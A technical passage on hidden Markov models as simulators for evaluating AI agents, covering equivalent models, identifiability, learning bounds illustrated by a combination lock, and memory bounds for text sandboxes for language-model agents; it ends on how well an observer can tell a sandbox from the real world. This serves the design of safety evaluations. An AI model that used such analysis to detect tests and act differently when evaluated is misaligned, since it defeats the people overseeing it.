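The 62/40 model is the 60/40 model in different coordinates. Let T₀ and T₁ be the 60/40 model's matrices for the two symbols, π its starting probabilities, and S the matrix with rows (1.1, −0.1) and (0, 1). The 62/40 model uses ST₀S⁻¹, ST₁S⁻¹ and πS⁻¹ instead. In the probability of any string, such as 01, the extra factors cancel:

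πS⁻¹ · ST₀S⁻¹ · ST₁S⁻¹ · e = πT₀T₁e.

Here e is the column of ones that adds up the final entries. Each row of S sums to one, so S⁻¹e = e and the last S⁻¹ drops out.

The first symbol is 0 with probability 1/2 × 0.6 + 1/2 × 0.4 = 0.5 in one model and 5/11 × 0.62 + 6/11 × 0.4 = 0.5 in the other. Both models give 00 a probability of 0.26, 000 a probability of 0.138 and 010 a probability of 0.116. By Paz's theorem, two models with two states each are equivalent if they agree on all strings of up to three symbols, so checking the eight three-symbol strings is enough.

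### A whole rectangle of models

*Equivalence of state representations for hidden Markov models* (Vanluyten, Willems and De Moor, 2008) describes all equivalent models of the same size when the number of hidden states equals the rank. Each one comes from an invertible matrix S whose rows sum to one, and every such S gives an equivalent model as long as no probability becomes negative.

If all the probabilities in the original model are positive, a small enough change of coordinates keeps them positive. The model therefore belongs to a continuous family of models with the same observations. The change of coordinates is an n × n matrix with fixed row sums, so n(n − 1) of its n² entries can be chosen freely. That is two entries for two states and 90 for ten.

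For the 60/40 process we can find the whole family of two-state models. Let p be an observer's probability that the next symbol is 0. It starts at 0.5, becomes 0.8 − 0.14/p after a 0, and becomes 0.4 + 0.04/(1 − p) after a 1. Because the rank is two, p determines all further predictions, so we can specify a two-state model by choosing a value of p for each state. The model works if 0.5 lies between the two values and each update takes both values to points between them, so that the simulator can reach the new value by choosing randomly between its two states.

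This holds exactly when the high state shows 0 with a probability between 0.541 and 0.924 and the low state shows 0 with a probability between 0.259 and 0.476. For example, a 90/30 model gives every string the same probability as the 60/40 model does.

The same calculation for the hidden bit allows only one choice of values for the states, 0.8 and 0.2. An agent that keeps holding can become almost certain of the bit, so the values must be at least that far apart, and values any further apart would require negative probabilities. The argument for a continuous family does not apply here because the bit's simulator has zeros in its transition probabilities.

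### Testing whether two models are equivalent

The four-state chain that Blackwell and Koopmans studied has twelve free transition probabilities, but eight string probabilities determine everything an observer can see. This leaves four parameters that no observer can infer. Edgar Gilbert extended the analysis in 1959. In *Equivalence and Reduction of Hidden Markov Models*, Balasubramanian (1993) calls Gilbert's answer more general but still partial.

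In *Identifiability of hidden Markov information sources and their minimum degrees of freedom*, Ito, Amari and Kobayashi (1992) used linear algebra to solve the problem for chains in which each state shows one fixed symbol. The modern form of their theorem leads to the same test as for signed models, which is to reduce both models to minimal size and then check whether an invertible matrix turns one into the other.

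Two vectors from each model determine this matrix. In the 60/40 model, they are the starting vector, (1/2, 1/2), and its product with T₀, (0.3, 0.2). The corresponding vectors in the 62/40 model are (5/11, 6/11) and (3/11, 5/22). Only one matrix takes the first pair to the second, and we then check whether it also turns T₀ and T₁ into their counterparts.

According to Balasubramanian, Ito and colleagues' algorithm takes exponential time in the size of the chain. His own tests take polynomial time and allow states that emit symbols at random. Deciding whether two given models are equivalent is therefore much easier than finding the smallest genuine model.

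*Local Equivalence Problem in Hidden Markov Model* (Hayashi, 2018) gives another bound on the length of the strings the test must compare. The bound is the number of future symbols needed to reveal every difference the outputs can ever reveal, plus the number of past symbols needed to reach every direction that histories can reach, plus one. For the 60/40 and 62/40 models, this gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, the same as Paz's bound. For two ten-state models with many symbols, it can still be 3, while Paz's bound is 19.

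Hayashi also works out which infinitesimal changes to a model leave the observations unchanged. Someone fitting a model to data cannot reduce the error in these directions of change by collecting more data of the same kind. The 60/40 model has two such directions.

### Outputs on states or on transitions

In the 60/40 model, the symbol and the next state depend on each other even when the present state is known. From the high state, a 0 leaves the world high five times out of six, but a 1 does so only half the time. Suppose a designer rules this out, so that the present state determines the chances of each symbol and the simulator draws the next state separately. Both symbols must then lead from a given state to the same mixture of next states, so each state's p has to solve

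0.8 − 0.14/p = 0.4 + 0.04/(1 − p).

The solutions are 0.827 and 0.423. Exactly one model in the rectangle, which we can call 83/42, attaches its outputs to states.

Vanluyten and colleagues prove in general that a model is unique up to relabelling if the outputs belong to states, the number of states equals the rank, no two states have the same output probabilities and the transition matrix is invertible. A change of coordinates would have to turn one diagonal matrix of output probabilities into another for every symbol at once, and only a reordering does that because the states' output probabilities all differ. Tune, Nguyen and Roughan (2013), in *Hidden Markov Model Identifiability via Tensors*, use results on when a tensor decomposition is unique to derive a necessary and sufficient condition for identifying a model's parameters.

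The uniqueness of the 83/42 model rests on the designer's assumption. It produces the same observations as the 60/40 model, so no experiment on this process can show that the outputs really belong to states. If each state has to show one fixed symbol, as in Blackwell and Koopmans's chain, the answer changes again:

| How the symbol arises | Smallest number of states | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|
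| Together with the next state | 2 | 2 |
| At random, from the present state alone | 2 | 0 |
| One fixed symbol for each state | 4 | 4 |

The last row needs four states, two that show 0 and two that show 1, because the observer's predictions can still vary after either symbol.

The theorem does not cover states with identical output probabilities. *Learning Parametric-Output HMMs with Two Aliased States* (2015) describes the identifiability of such models as a long-standing problem with only partial solutions. A signed model can mix two such states freely without changing any observation, but in a genuine model, zeros may prevent this. For example, the three-state simulator of the three-card deck is unique even though two of the colour patterns, BRB and BBR, both show black. The robot can become certain of each pattern, so the states cannot be closer together, and moving them further apart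 would give some sequence of colours a negative probability.

Noisy linear sensors have a similar ambiguity. Vanluyten and colleagues note that even in fixed coordinates, the statistics of the readings generally don't determine how much of the noise disturbs the machine and how much disturbs only the sensor. They do if the two kinds of noise are independent, the state's transition matrix is invertible and the sensors can tell all states apart at a single step.

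### Reading the agent's effects from the hidden state

The differences between these models matter to an evaluator who wants to know what the agent did to the world, but not to an operator who only wants to generate observations, since every model in the rectangle needs two states and gives the agent the same experience.

Suppose the agent also has a button. In the 60/40 model, pressing it shows a 0 and always puts the world in the high state. The other models can reproduce the button's effects on the observations, but they describe its effect on the hidden state differently:

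| Model | Share of time in the high state, without the button | Chance that the button leads to the high state |
|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 50% | 100% |
| 62/40 | 45% | 91% |
| 90/30 | 33% | 50% |
| 83/42 | 19% | 44% |

Suppose the high state stands for a leaking tank, and an evaluator wants to know whether pressing the button causes a leak. Depending on the model, the probability that it does can be anything from 28% to 100%. In every model, however, the next symbol after a press is 0 with probability 0.6 if the button isn't pressed again. The evaluator can rely on statements like this because they concern the observations.

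A designer who built the simulator from knowledge of the tank knows which state represents the leak. That knowledge comes from outside the interface, and a model fitted to the agent's logs or compressed to reproduce them doesn't have to preserve it.

### Consequences that never reach the agent

Minimisation can also remove the leak altogether. Rosas and colleagues recommend leaving out whatever makes no difference from the agent's perspective. But many of the harms a safety test should detect fall on other people, and the agent never observes them.

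Suppose an agent runs a plant beside a river. At each step it either treats its waste or dumps it, and either way its only reading is the result of a fair coin toss. The third dump kills the fish. The smallest exact sandbox has one state and no river, so its state is the same whether the agent has dumped waste a thousand times or never. Minimal linear models leave out Kalman's unobservable variables in the same way.

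This is a serious objection to using the agent's interface as the standard for a sandbox. The result about the agent's experience is still correct, but a faithful test of behaviour may not record the damage.

The remedy is to add whatever the evaluator scores as an output, then find the smallest realization of the enlarged interface. Unlike a reward, this output must be hidden from the agent, because an agent that could see it would be in a different world. If the death of the fish is an output, the plant needs four states, for zero, one, two, and three or more dumps.

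The enlarged interface never needs fewer states than the original, because any simulator for it also works for the original if one ignores the extra output. How many more it needs depends on how much detail the evaluator wants. For the deck with six red and seven black cards:

| What the evaluator records about the top card | Smallest number of states | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 1,716 | 11 |
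| Colour, and whether it is the ace of spades | 12,012 | 14 |
| Exactly which card it is | 6,227,020,800 | 33 |

In the leaking-tank world, the extra output adds no states, because a gauge that shows the evaluator the hidden state needs only the two states the simulator already has. But the four models predict different gauge readings. To choose between them, the evaluator needs real measurements from the tank, which the agent's logs don't contain.

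The evaluator can instead keep the sandbox small and work out the damage afterwards. Since the agent reacts only to its observations, the log of a run contains everything the agent contributed. The evaluator can feed this log into a detailed model of the river and compute the probability that the fish died. This method requires a detailed model and storage for the log, and the evaluator cannot use it to stop a run the moment harm occurs.

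Both methods cover only the consequences that someone thought to include. If nobody lists the river, the smallest simulator will not contain it, however accurately it reproduces the readings. An evaluator looking for unforeseen harm therefore has a reason to simulate more than the agent's interface requires.

### Running the world backwards

After an accident, an evaluator may want to trace the bad outcome back to its causes. Rosas and colleagues call this reverse interpretability. They call a transducer *reversible* if it has a second table of probabilities for running backwards. Given the next state and the action that led to it, this table gives the probability of each combination of previous state and observation.

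Their Theorem 4 says when such a table exists: once the next state and the latest action are known, the agent's other actions must give no further information about the previous state. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a previous state is proportional to

P(previous state, given the earlier actions) × P(next state, given the previous state and the latest action).

The earlier actions enter only through the first factor. They drop out if the agent's actions never change the probabilities of the hidden states, which is why every hidden Markov model without actions is reversible. They also drop out if the next state and the latest action determine the previous state. For this reason, a robot that can only move the top card of a deck to the bottom or the bottom card to the top has a reversible world.

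Rosas and colleagues say that the original card robot, which can shuffle, does not. This depends on how the deck starts. If it starts in a known order, the order just before the first shuffle depends on how many cards the robot had moved, and a backward simulator given only "shuffle" cannot recover that number. But if the deck starts freshly shuffled, all orders remain equally likely whatever the robot does. The simulator can then run backwards, undoing each move and drawing a new random order at each shuffle.

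Their clearest example of an irreversible world is a channel that repeats the agent's previous action, because a simulator running backwards would have to output each action before receiving it.

Permanent damage causes the same difficulty, and the accidents an evaluator most wants to trace often involve it. Suppose an agent can knock over a vase that starts intact. If the vase is broken after a knock, a backward simulator that receives only the latest action cannot determine whether that knock or an earlier one broke it.

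The evaluator usually has the complete log, however, and Rosas and colleagues show that any transducer can run backwards with the whole action sequence. They also give a way to compute *retrodictive beliefs*, the probabilities of the initial states given everything that happened later. It uses a table with the joint probability of each initial and each present state, and updates this table by one matrix multiplication per step. After two 0s in the 60/40 model, without the button, the table looks like this:

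| | Now high | Now low |
|---|---|---|
| Started high | 50% | 15% |
| Started low | 15% | 19% |

There is therefore about a 65% probability that the world started in the high state. But the same two symbols give 62% in the 62/40 model, 74% in the 90/30 model and 38% in the 83/42 model, so this retrodiction is only as reliable as the hidden states the model assumes.

Questions about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently are even harder. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons and sees a fair coin toss either way. One simulator tosses a coin in advance and shows the result whichever button the agent presses. Another also tosses a coin in advance, but shows the result if the agent presses left and the opposite if it presses right. If the agent pressed left and saw heads, pressing right would certainly have shown heads in the first simulator and tails in the second.

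Rosas and colleagues describe a model called "Sunef the prophet", the counterpart of the Funes model, which remembers everything. Sunef draws an answer to every possible sequence of actions before the run begins. Its two buttons have independent results, so the right button would have shown heads with probability 1/2. All three simulators have the same interface, and no test can distinguish them because the agent never presses both buttons at the same step.

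## A combination lock, and what finite tests can show

Even perfect statistics cannot distinguish the 60/40 model from the 62/40 one. Most builders have only a log of some runs and must estimate the probabilities from it. If part of the world's behaviour never occurred during those runs, no estimate will include it.

### Ten keys and a six-key code

Suppose the world is a lock with ten keys and a six-key code. A right key brings it one step closer to opening, and a wrong key sends it back to the start. The display shows "closed" after every press except the one that completes the code. After that press, it shows "open" and the lock returns to the start.

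A simulator only has to store how many correct keys in a row the agent has just pressed, from zero to five, so six states are enough. A block of the Hankel matrix shows that six are also necessary. Its histories are the first 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 keys of the code, and its futures are the keys still missing after each history, with "open" after the last one. Each history followed by its own missing keys opens the lock. A shorter history followed by those same keys does not, because the total number of presses is less than five. The block therefore has ones on its diagonal and zeros on one side of it, so its rank is six. The lock is deterministic, so the history determines the state, and the predictive-state count is also six.

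An agent that presses 10,000 keys at random has at most a 0.9995% chance of opening the lock. The lock opens only if six presses in a row match the code, and there are 9,995 places where such a match could begin, each with a one in a million chance of being a match. On average, the agent needs 10 + 100 + … + 1,000,000 = 1,111,110 random presses to open the lock for the first time, while an agent that knows the code needs six.

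At least 99 out of 100 such logs therefore contain only "closed". The smallest simulator that fits them has one state and never opens. This is a good sandbox for another agent that presses keys at random, since the real lock would open in at most 1% of runs of 10,000 presses. But if an agent has read the code in a document, the sandbox is wrong at the sixth press, and the evaluator concludes that the agent can't open the lock.

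This sandbox, like one fitted to a single policy, fails when a different agent uses it. But random pressing includes every action, so a long enough log would cover the whole lock.

### What a log can rule out

As with the linear sensor, once the builder has discounted whatever sampling noise could explain, the rank estimated from a log is only a lower bound on the true rank. After 10,000 random presses without an opening, the world could still be a lock with a ten-key code, which would have stayed closed with probability at least 99.9999%. Ruling out a six-key code with 99% confidence would take about 5.1 million presses without an opening, and ruling out a seven-key code would take about 51 million.

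The same holds for machines without randomness, as Lee and Yannakakis explain in *Conformance Testing*. For any test sequence, one can construct a machine that differs from the one being tested but gives the same outputs, because the test may never reach the part where the two differ. Testers therefore have to assume a limit on the number of states, and a higher limit requires much longer tests. In *Testing, Optimization, and Games*, Yannakakis credits Edward Moore with showing that identifying a lock with n states and d keys can take d^(n−1) attempts. (The lock has a separate state for "open", so its code is n − 1 keys long.) Allowing for k extra states makes a test longer by a factor of d^k, so with ten keys, three extra states require a thousand times as many presses.

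The lock is hard to learn because it gives no sign of progress. If it clicked after every right key, the agent could find the code one key at a time. After k right keys, a wrong guess would use one press, and getting back to the same place would take k more. The agent would make at most nine wrong guesses at each position.

| Who presses the keys | Presses until the lock opens |
|---|---|
| An agent that knows the code | 6 |
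| An agent that hears a click after each right key | at most 195, about 100 on average |
| An agent that presses at random | about 1.1 million on average |

Researchers in reinforcement learning use such locks to prove that some worlds are hard to learn. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that an ordinary lock becomes easy once the learner can see when it leaves the right path, because each of these observations eliminates many candidate codes. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) describes an intermediate case, in which each observation shows with probability α whether the learner is still on the right path, and is otherwise a meaningless dummy. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023) points out that if all the observations before the end are dummies, guessing the code from scratch takes a number of attempts exponential in its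 length.

Better access to the world does not always help. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers learners that can query any state whose description they have, or restart from a range of states. In its locks, each hidden state can produce exponentially many different observations, so a learner rarely recognises where it is. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) uses a similar lock that requires the same L-bit key in successive blocks. Guessing the key in runs from the usual start takes a number of samples exponential in L, and restarts do not remove the difficulty.

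### Typical worlds need only short strings

Locks are a worst case. Huang, Ge and colleagues (2014), in *Minimal Realization Problems for Hidden Markov Models*, study worlds without actions whose probabilities are in *general position*, meaning that they satisfy no special equations, as if someone had drawn them all at random. For a world with k hidden states and d symbols, their theorem says that the probabilities of all strings of length

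N = 2n + 1, with n > 8⌈log_d k⌉,

determine the probabilities of every longer string. (The brackets mean rounding up.) The number of strings is then polynomial in k, whereas the bound of 2k − 1 symbols that covers every hidden Markov model leads to exponentially many.

The algorithm is a version of Ho and Kalman's with one shifted table for each symbol. Its main table, H, has a row for each string of n future symbols and a column for each string of n past ones. For each symbol j, the shifted table H_j has the same rows and columns, but with j inserted between the past and the future. Factoring H and solving for one matrix per symbol gives the smallest signed model.

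For typical worlds, a genuine model is no harder to find. Each H_j is a product A D_j Bᵀ, where column s of A lists the probabilities of all futures from hidden state s, B does the same for pasts, and D_j is diagonal. Only D_j changes with the symbol, so the algorithm can mix the tables H_j with two different sets of random weights, to get M₁ and M₂, and compute the eigenvectors of M₁M₂⁻¹ (with a suitable inverse on the space they span), which are the columns of A up to scaling. The transition probabilities follow from these columns. The algorithm doesn't have to search for nonnegative coordinates, because the only solution consists of the true probabilities.

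The proof of the theorem needs only one example, for each k and d, of a model where H reaches rank k. H reaches rank k if certain determinants are nonzero. These determinants are polynomials in the model's probabilities, and a polynomial that is nonzero somewhere is nonzero almost everywhere. To show that an example exists, Huang and colleagues take a world that cycles through k states in a fixed order, give each state random output weights, and show that the columns are independent with positive probability.

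That argument assumes an alphabet of at least 475 symbols, a condition the theorem doesn't state. For smaller alphabets, the better evidence is their computer check, which found that n = ⌈log_d k⌉ was enough in every case with 2 ≤ d ≤ k < 3,000. They conjecture that this holds in general. For 100 states and two symbols, the check gives strings of 15 symbols, the theorem's formula gives 115, and the bound for all hidden Markov models gives 199.

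### Why designed worlds can be exceptions

The exceptions to the theorem form a set of *measure zero*, which means that randomly drawn probabilities fall in it with probability zero. But a designer doesn't choose a lock's probabilities at random. Most of the probabilities are exactly zero or one, and five of the six states show "closed" whatever the agent presses.

If the keys are pressed at random and count as part of the output, the lock is a world without actions, and we can ask how long its strings must be. A lock at the start and a lock with one right key entered behave identically over futures of four presses, because neither can open in time. Telling them apart takes futures of five presses. A code of 100 keys needs futures of 99 presses, while a typical world with 100 states and two symbols needs futures of only seven symbols.

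Huang and colleagues say in passing that two hidden states with the same output probabilities can always be merged. Ohta corrects this. In the lock, merging the five states that always show "closed" would remove the code. The letter-and-digit world is a different kind of exception. It has five hidden states but a rank of only four, and almost every small change to its probabilities would raise the rank to five.

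Some exceptions are harmless. Huang and colleagues mention worlds whose hidden state never changes. One such world picks one of 100 biased coins at the start and tosses it forever. Only the number of heads matters, so n tosses provide n + 1 independent columns. The algorithm therefore needs 99 tosses on each side, but such a world is easy to learn in other ways. The thirteen-card deck is barely an exception. If the robot only moves cards, strings of 12 colours are enough to separate all 1,716 patterns, compared with 11 symbols for a typical world of that size.

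A world outside the exceptional set can still be hard to learn. If a builder changed every probability in the lock by a random amount of about one in a billion, the lock would almost surely be in general position. Short strings would then determine the code in principle, but only through differences of that size. Detecting those differences would take something like a billion observations, far more than finding the code by luck.

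### Learning from samples

So the amount of data depends on how far a world is from the exceptions, which the smallest relevant singular value measures. Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2008), in *A Spectral Algorithm for Learning Hidden Markov Models*, made this precise. Their method needs only triples of consecutive observations:

1. Count how often each symbol, each pair and each triple occurs.
2. Compute a singular value decomposition of the table of pairs and keep the m strongest directions, where m is the number of hidden states.
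3. Within those directions, multiply the table of triples for each middle symbol by the inverse of the table of pairs. This gives one m × m matrix per symbol.

The result is a signed model, and such models can produce negative "probabilities". The guarantee requires that the world can start in any state, that the transition matrix is invertible, and that no state's output distribution is a mixture of the others'. The lock badly violates the last condition. Longer strings can sometimes replace single symbols, as in Huang and colleagues' method.

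Let σ_O be the smallest singular value of the matrix of output probabilities, and σ_P the m-th singular value of the table of pairs. For the estimated probabilities of all strings of length t to have a total error of at most ε, with probability 1 − η, the number of triples must be at least a constant times

(t²/ε²) × m / (σ_O² σ_P⁴) × log(1/η),

plus a term with a lower power of σ_P that also depends on how many symbols are common.

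A two-state world shows how quickly this grows. Suppose each state lasts for another step with probability 0.9, and the states show 1 with probabilities 0.5 + δ and 0.5 − δ. Then σ_O = 2δ and σ_P = 1.6δ², so the expression is proportional to 1/δ¹⁰. If δ falls from 0.3 to 0.03, the guarantee requires ten billion times as much data. The true requirement grows more slowly. A builder needs about 50 independent pairs to detect any dependence between successive symbols when δ = 0.3, and about 480,000 when δ = 0.03.

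Huang and colleagues' bound on the number of samples needed is proportional to 1/σ⁸, where σ is the k-th singular value of H. When keys are pressed at random, the lock is one key away from opening only nine millionths of the time, so σ, here the sixth singular value, is at most 0.000009, and 1/σ⁸ exceeds 10⁴⁰. Yet five or six million presses would usually show several openings, all after the same six keys. The bounds guarantee that a certain amount of data is enough, but much less may also be enough.

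Hsu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in predicting the next symbol. The bound doesn't get worse as the run gets longer, because each new observation helps correct the estimated state, but they assume that every combination of symbol and transition has a positive probability. Their analysis uses separate runs with the same starting distribution. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn Hidden Markov Models In-context* (2025) extends it to a single long log, which may be all a builder has, using the fact that observations far apart in time depend only weakly on each other.

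### Counting the hidden states

The algorithm takes the number of states as an input, so the builder has to estimate it. The builder can do this by counting the singular values above the noise, as in Kung's method. With N independent pairs, the error in the table is roughly 1/√N. For δ = 0.03, the second singular value is 0.00144, so the world appears to have one state until the builder has about half a million pairs. The estimate tends to rise as data accumulate, and a stable estimate may only mean that the next state is too rare or has too small an effect to detect.

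Hsu and colleagues suggest *cross-validation*, which means fitting models of several sizes to part of the data and keeping the one that best predicts the rest. This guards against models that are too large. It doesn't help with the lock, because if the log contains no opening, neither does the held-back part, and the one-state model predicts that part perfectly.

In *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*, Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026) apply these methods to worlds with actions, so that robots can learn mechanisms such as locks without a list of the possible states. Their robot acts at random, estimates the Hankel matrix from one long log, and estimates the number of hidden states by counting the singular values above a threshold. As the data grows without limit, the count becomes correct if random actions keep leading to every state, with no fixed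 period, and if the matrix's rank equals the number of hidden states.

The six-key lock meets these conditions, so the method would eventually count six states, though not before the lock first opens. However, Shaw and colleagues can recover transitions only between groups of states, where the states in a group look the same under every action with an invertible transition matrix. If each key press has some chance of not registering, the lock's actions typically have invertible matrices, but the first five states still look the same. The method would then separate the state one key short of opening from the other five, without recovering how the lock moves among those five.

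In the experiments, each repeated with 100 random seeds, the spectral method's estimates approached the true observation probabilities. The standard alternative, *expectation-maximization*, repeatedly estimates the hidden states and refits the model to those estimates. It consistently converged to models that predicted the observations correctly but had the wrong matrices.

### When the data are there but the pattern is hard to find

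Random pressing fails because it rarely opens the lock. In other worlds, a log of modest size contains all the information a builder needs, but no known algorithm can extract it quickly.

Suppose a world shows the results of fifty fair coin tosses as 0s and 1s, then one more bit, and starts over. The last bit indicates whether a secret subset of the tosses contains an odd number of 1s, but it is wrong 10% of the time. A simulator needs only about 100 states, because it only has to track the position in the run and whether the number of 1s so far in the secret subset is odd. If a builder's statistics omit even one toss in that subset, the remaining bits look like independent coin flips.

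There are 2⁵⁰ subsets, about 10¹⁵. The right one predicts the last bit 90% of the time and every other one 50% of the time, so 500 runs are almost certainly enough to single it out. But trying all the subsets takes far too long. Linear algebra would find the right one quickly if its predictions were always correct, but it fails when some are wrong. This is the *noisy parity* problem, and cryptographers commonly assume that no polynomial-time method solves it. Hsu and colleagues report that Sebastiaan Terwijn proved in 2002, under assumptions of this kind, that hidden Markov models are hard to learn in general, even for a learner who only wants accurate probabilities, not the hidden states.

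Huang and colleagues use a version of this world to show that the strings must sometimes be as long as the whole run. In it, the last bit depends on every toss except one at an unknown position. This leaves only as many candidates as there are tosses, so a learner who knows the design can test them one by one. The problem is computationally hard only if the last bit can depend on an arbitrary subset of the tosses.

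The typical case is again very different for deterministic machines. *Polynomial-Time Learning of Random Automata from One Label per Word* (Cheng, 2026) considers an automaton with n states and two inputs whose transitions were drawn at random. The learner sees random input words of the same length, each with one bit indicating whether the automaton accepts it. For almost all such automata, Cheng's algorithm learns in polynomial time to predict this bit for new random words, whichever states accept.

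The polynomial is enormous. Even in a simpler version of the algorithm, the first batch of data alone grows like n^573,722 for words of length n. Part of that size may come from the proof rather than the algorithm. The algorithm relies on an approximation that improves with longer histories. Cheng computed its error for 24 random automata with 64 states, and the median fell from 8.77 after three letters to 0.000016 after forty. But Cheng used exact probabilities, so the results don't show how much data a practical version would need.

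The guarantee also covers only random words. For the six-key lock, the rule "it never opens" is wrong for only one six-key word in a million, so it would score as an excellent predictor. But an agent that knows the code will type that word. A small average error over random actions is therefore weak evidence that a sandbox will be accurate for agents that do not act at random.

### With and without the description

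A builder who has the lock's description doesn't need any of this data. If the world is a finite machine without randomness, merging equivalent states gives the unique smallest simulator in polynomial time, as Lee and Yannakakis explain. For a random world, finding the smallest genuine model can still be hard.

A tester can also use the description to check a finished device. Lee and Yannakakis describe a test for a machine with p inputs, n states and a reliable reset button. For each state and each input, the tester resets the machine, brings it to that state, applies the input, and then applies short sequences that distinguish the correct next state from the others. The test takes on the order of pn³ steps, which is 2,160 for the lock, and finds every fault as long as the device has no more states than its description. Yannakakis reports that about pn steps, ignoring logarithmic factors,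 are enough for almost all machines.

Someone with the description can tell in advance whether data could ever reveal the hidden model. Zubia and Jansen prove that an algorithm with polynomial memory can decide whether any given hidden Markov model is identifiable. For some families of models, though, the question is coNP-hard, so there is probably no fast method. Without the description, finding the smallest machine that fits a log can be hard even when nothing is random. Zubia and Jansen cite E. Mark Gold's 1978 proof that this problem is NP-complete for deterministic automata and labelled examples.

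Yannakakis describes an arrangement between the two, due to Dana Angluin, in which a learner tests the machine and proposes a model. A teacher who has the machine's description either accepts the model or returns an input on which the model fails. With a reset button, the learner finds the exact machine after a polynomial number of steps. For the lock, the learner would first propose a box that never opens, and the teacher would have to reply with an input that contains the code.

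## A text environment for a language-model agent

Many AI agents now work on computers. Such an agent uses a language model, a program that extends a text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model writes a command, reads the text that comes back and writes the next command. A sandbox for such an agent simulates a computer whose files the agent can edit, as well as people who answer its messages. Nobody could write out the Hankel matrix of this world, but one block of it is easy to describe and gives a useful bound.

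### One kilobyte

Let the agent save a file of 1,024 bytes, or 8,192 bits, and read it back later. The computer answers every save with "saved". For the rows of the block, take the 2^8192 possible saves. For the columns, take the command "read" followed by each of the 2^8192 possible contents. Given the commands, an entry is 1 if the computer returns what the agent saved, and 0 otherwise. For a file of only two bits, the block looks like this:

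| Agent saved | Reads 00 | Reads 01 | Reads 10 | Reads 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rows are independent, so the rank for the full kilobyte is at least 2^8192. An exact sandbox must therefore store at least 8,192 bits, whatever else the computer does. Using a rule that changes with time doesn't lower this bound, because the kilobyte could hold any of its possible contents at the same step.

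Quantum memory doesn't help either. The computer returns the right file with certainty, so the memory needs 2^8192 states that a measurement can always tell apart, which takes 8,192 two-level units (qubits). The rank bound alone gives a minimum of only 4,096 qubits, because the limit on the rank is d² for a quantum memory with d levels, instead of d, according to *Hankel Submatrices with Bounded Word Length* (2026).

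The bound also applies if the evaluator uses a second language model to simulate the computer. If that model has no file system, its only memory is the transcript. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token records at most 16.6 bits, so the file takes up at least 494 tokens. If those tokens drop out of the transcript before the agent reads the file, the model can't reliably return it.

An ordinary file system achieves the bound by storing the file. For a gigabyte of writable storage, the minimum is about 8.6 billion bits, the same as on the real machine. Any savings must come from parts of the world that the agent cannot write to or read.

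### States multiply, bits add

If the agent also has a calendar with 2^1000 possible states, any state of the file can occur with any state of the calendar, so the two together have 2^9192 states. Storing the current state takes only 8,192 + 1,000 = 9,192 bits. Counting states therefore makes a world with many parts look far harder to simulate than it is.

Boyd and colleagues show that the numbers of states multiply in the same way when one part's output feeds into another. Their main example is a model of a solar-powered Mars rover, built from modules for position, weather and battery. If these had 1,000, 10 and 100 states, a single combined model would have a million. Its transition table would need 10¹² entries for each combination of action and observation, while the three separate tables would have about a million in total. The current state takes about 20 bits either way, so using modules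 reduces computation and table size but not the memory needed to store the state.

Boyd and colleagues also give a method for finding the modules in an existing model. It tests whether a group of outputs and hidden variables could be a transducer that takes all the other outputs as its input. The group passes if, given its present hidden state and future inputs, its past adds no information about its future. The remaining variables must also be able to run without the group. The algorithm splits off the smallest group that passes, then repeats the search on the rest.

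In a version of the rover with a heater, the algorithm first splits off the camera images together with the position. The battery and the temperature have to stay in one module, because the heater draws on the battery and the cold makes the battery less efficient. The algorithm then splits off the weather, which the agent's commands don't affect.

A second test, which needs no hidden variables, measures how much past outputs help predict future inputs beyond what past inputs already predict. An output cannot respond to an input that has not arrived, so a positive value cannot come from the future inputs influencing the past outputs.

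This makes the second test hard to use on an agent's logs. An agent chooses its next command after reading the last output, so past outputs help predict future commands, even though the computer is responding to the agent's commands. Boyd and colleagues restrict their method to networks without such feedback. A text environment also has internal loops. Saving an attachment copies text from the mail program to the file system, and attaching a file copies text back, so the method would have to treat the two as one module. The method also needs probabilities over long histories, and Boyd and colleagues have not yet tried it on real systems.

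They prove that if each module is the smallest predictive model of its own interface, the combined model is the smallest for the whole. This can fail if the first module never sends some of the signals that the second would respond to. For example, suppose the second module stores a bit from the agent and reveals it only after a certain signal. If the first module never sends that signal, the bit never affects the output, so the combined model is larger than necessary.

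### What the number of bits leaves out

An encyclopedia that the agent can read but not change adds no states, however long it is, because the count covers only what can differ from one history to another. The simulator still has to store the encyclopedia as part of its program. If the evaluator wants fresh emails in every run, the simulator can generate each one when the agent opens it, but then has to store the text in case the agent opens the email again.

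Like any bound on memory, this one also leaves out computing time. If the agent's kilobyte contains a program, the sandbox may have to run it, and a program with 8,192 bits of memory can go through as many as 2^8192 configurations before repeating one.

The largest omission is the work of determining the probabilities. A designer can install the real software to handle the files, but no such software exists for the people who answer messages. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible messages of 20 tokens, and the right reply to each may depend on everything said before.

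The same explosion occurs when the modelled system is itself a program. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning a one-layer transformer into a signed model by filling in a Hankel matrix and keeping its largest singular values. With 100,000 tokens and strings of up to two tokens, that matrix already has about 10²⁰ entries. The method's first step, which rewrites the transformer as a network with a fixed-size memory, works for only one position in the text, because every new token changes how the transformer weighs all the earlier ones. The network therefore has to go through the text again for each new token.

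### A sandbox that is almost right

A designer who can't get the probabilities exactly right needs to know how much the errors matter. The *total variation distance* between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences over all outcomes. (Agarwal and colleagues use the whole sum, which is twice as large.)

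This distance limits how well anyone can tell the sandbox from the world. Let an observer see one complete run, which is equally likely to come from either. Any method of guessing amounts to choosing a set A of runs and answering "sandbox" when the run belongs to A. If P gives the probabilities in the world and Q those in the sandbox, the chance of a correct guess is

½ Q(A) + ½ (1 − P(A)) = ½ + ½ (Q(A) − P(A)),

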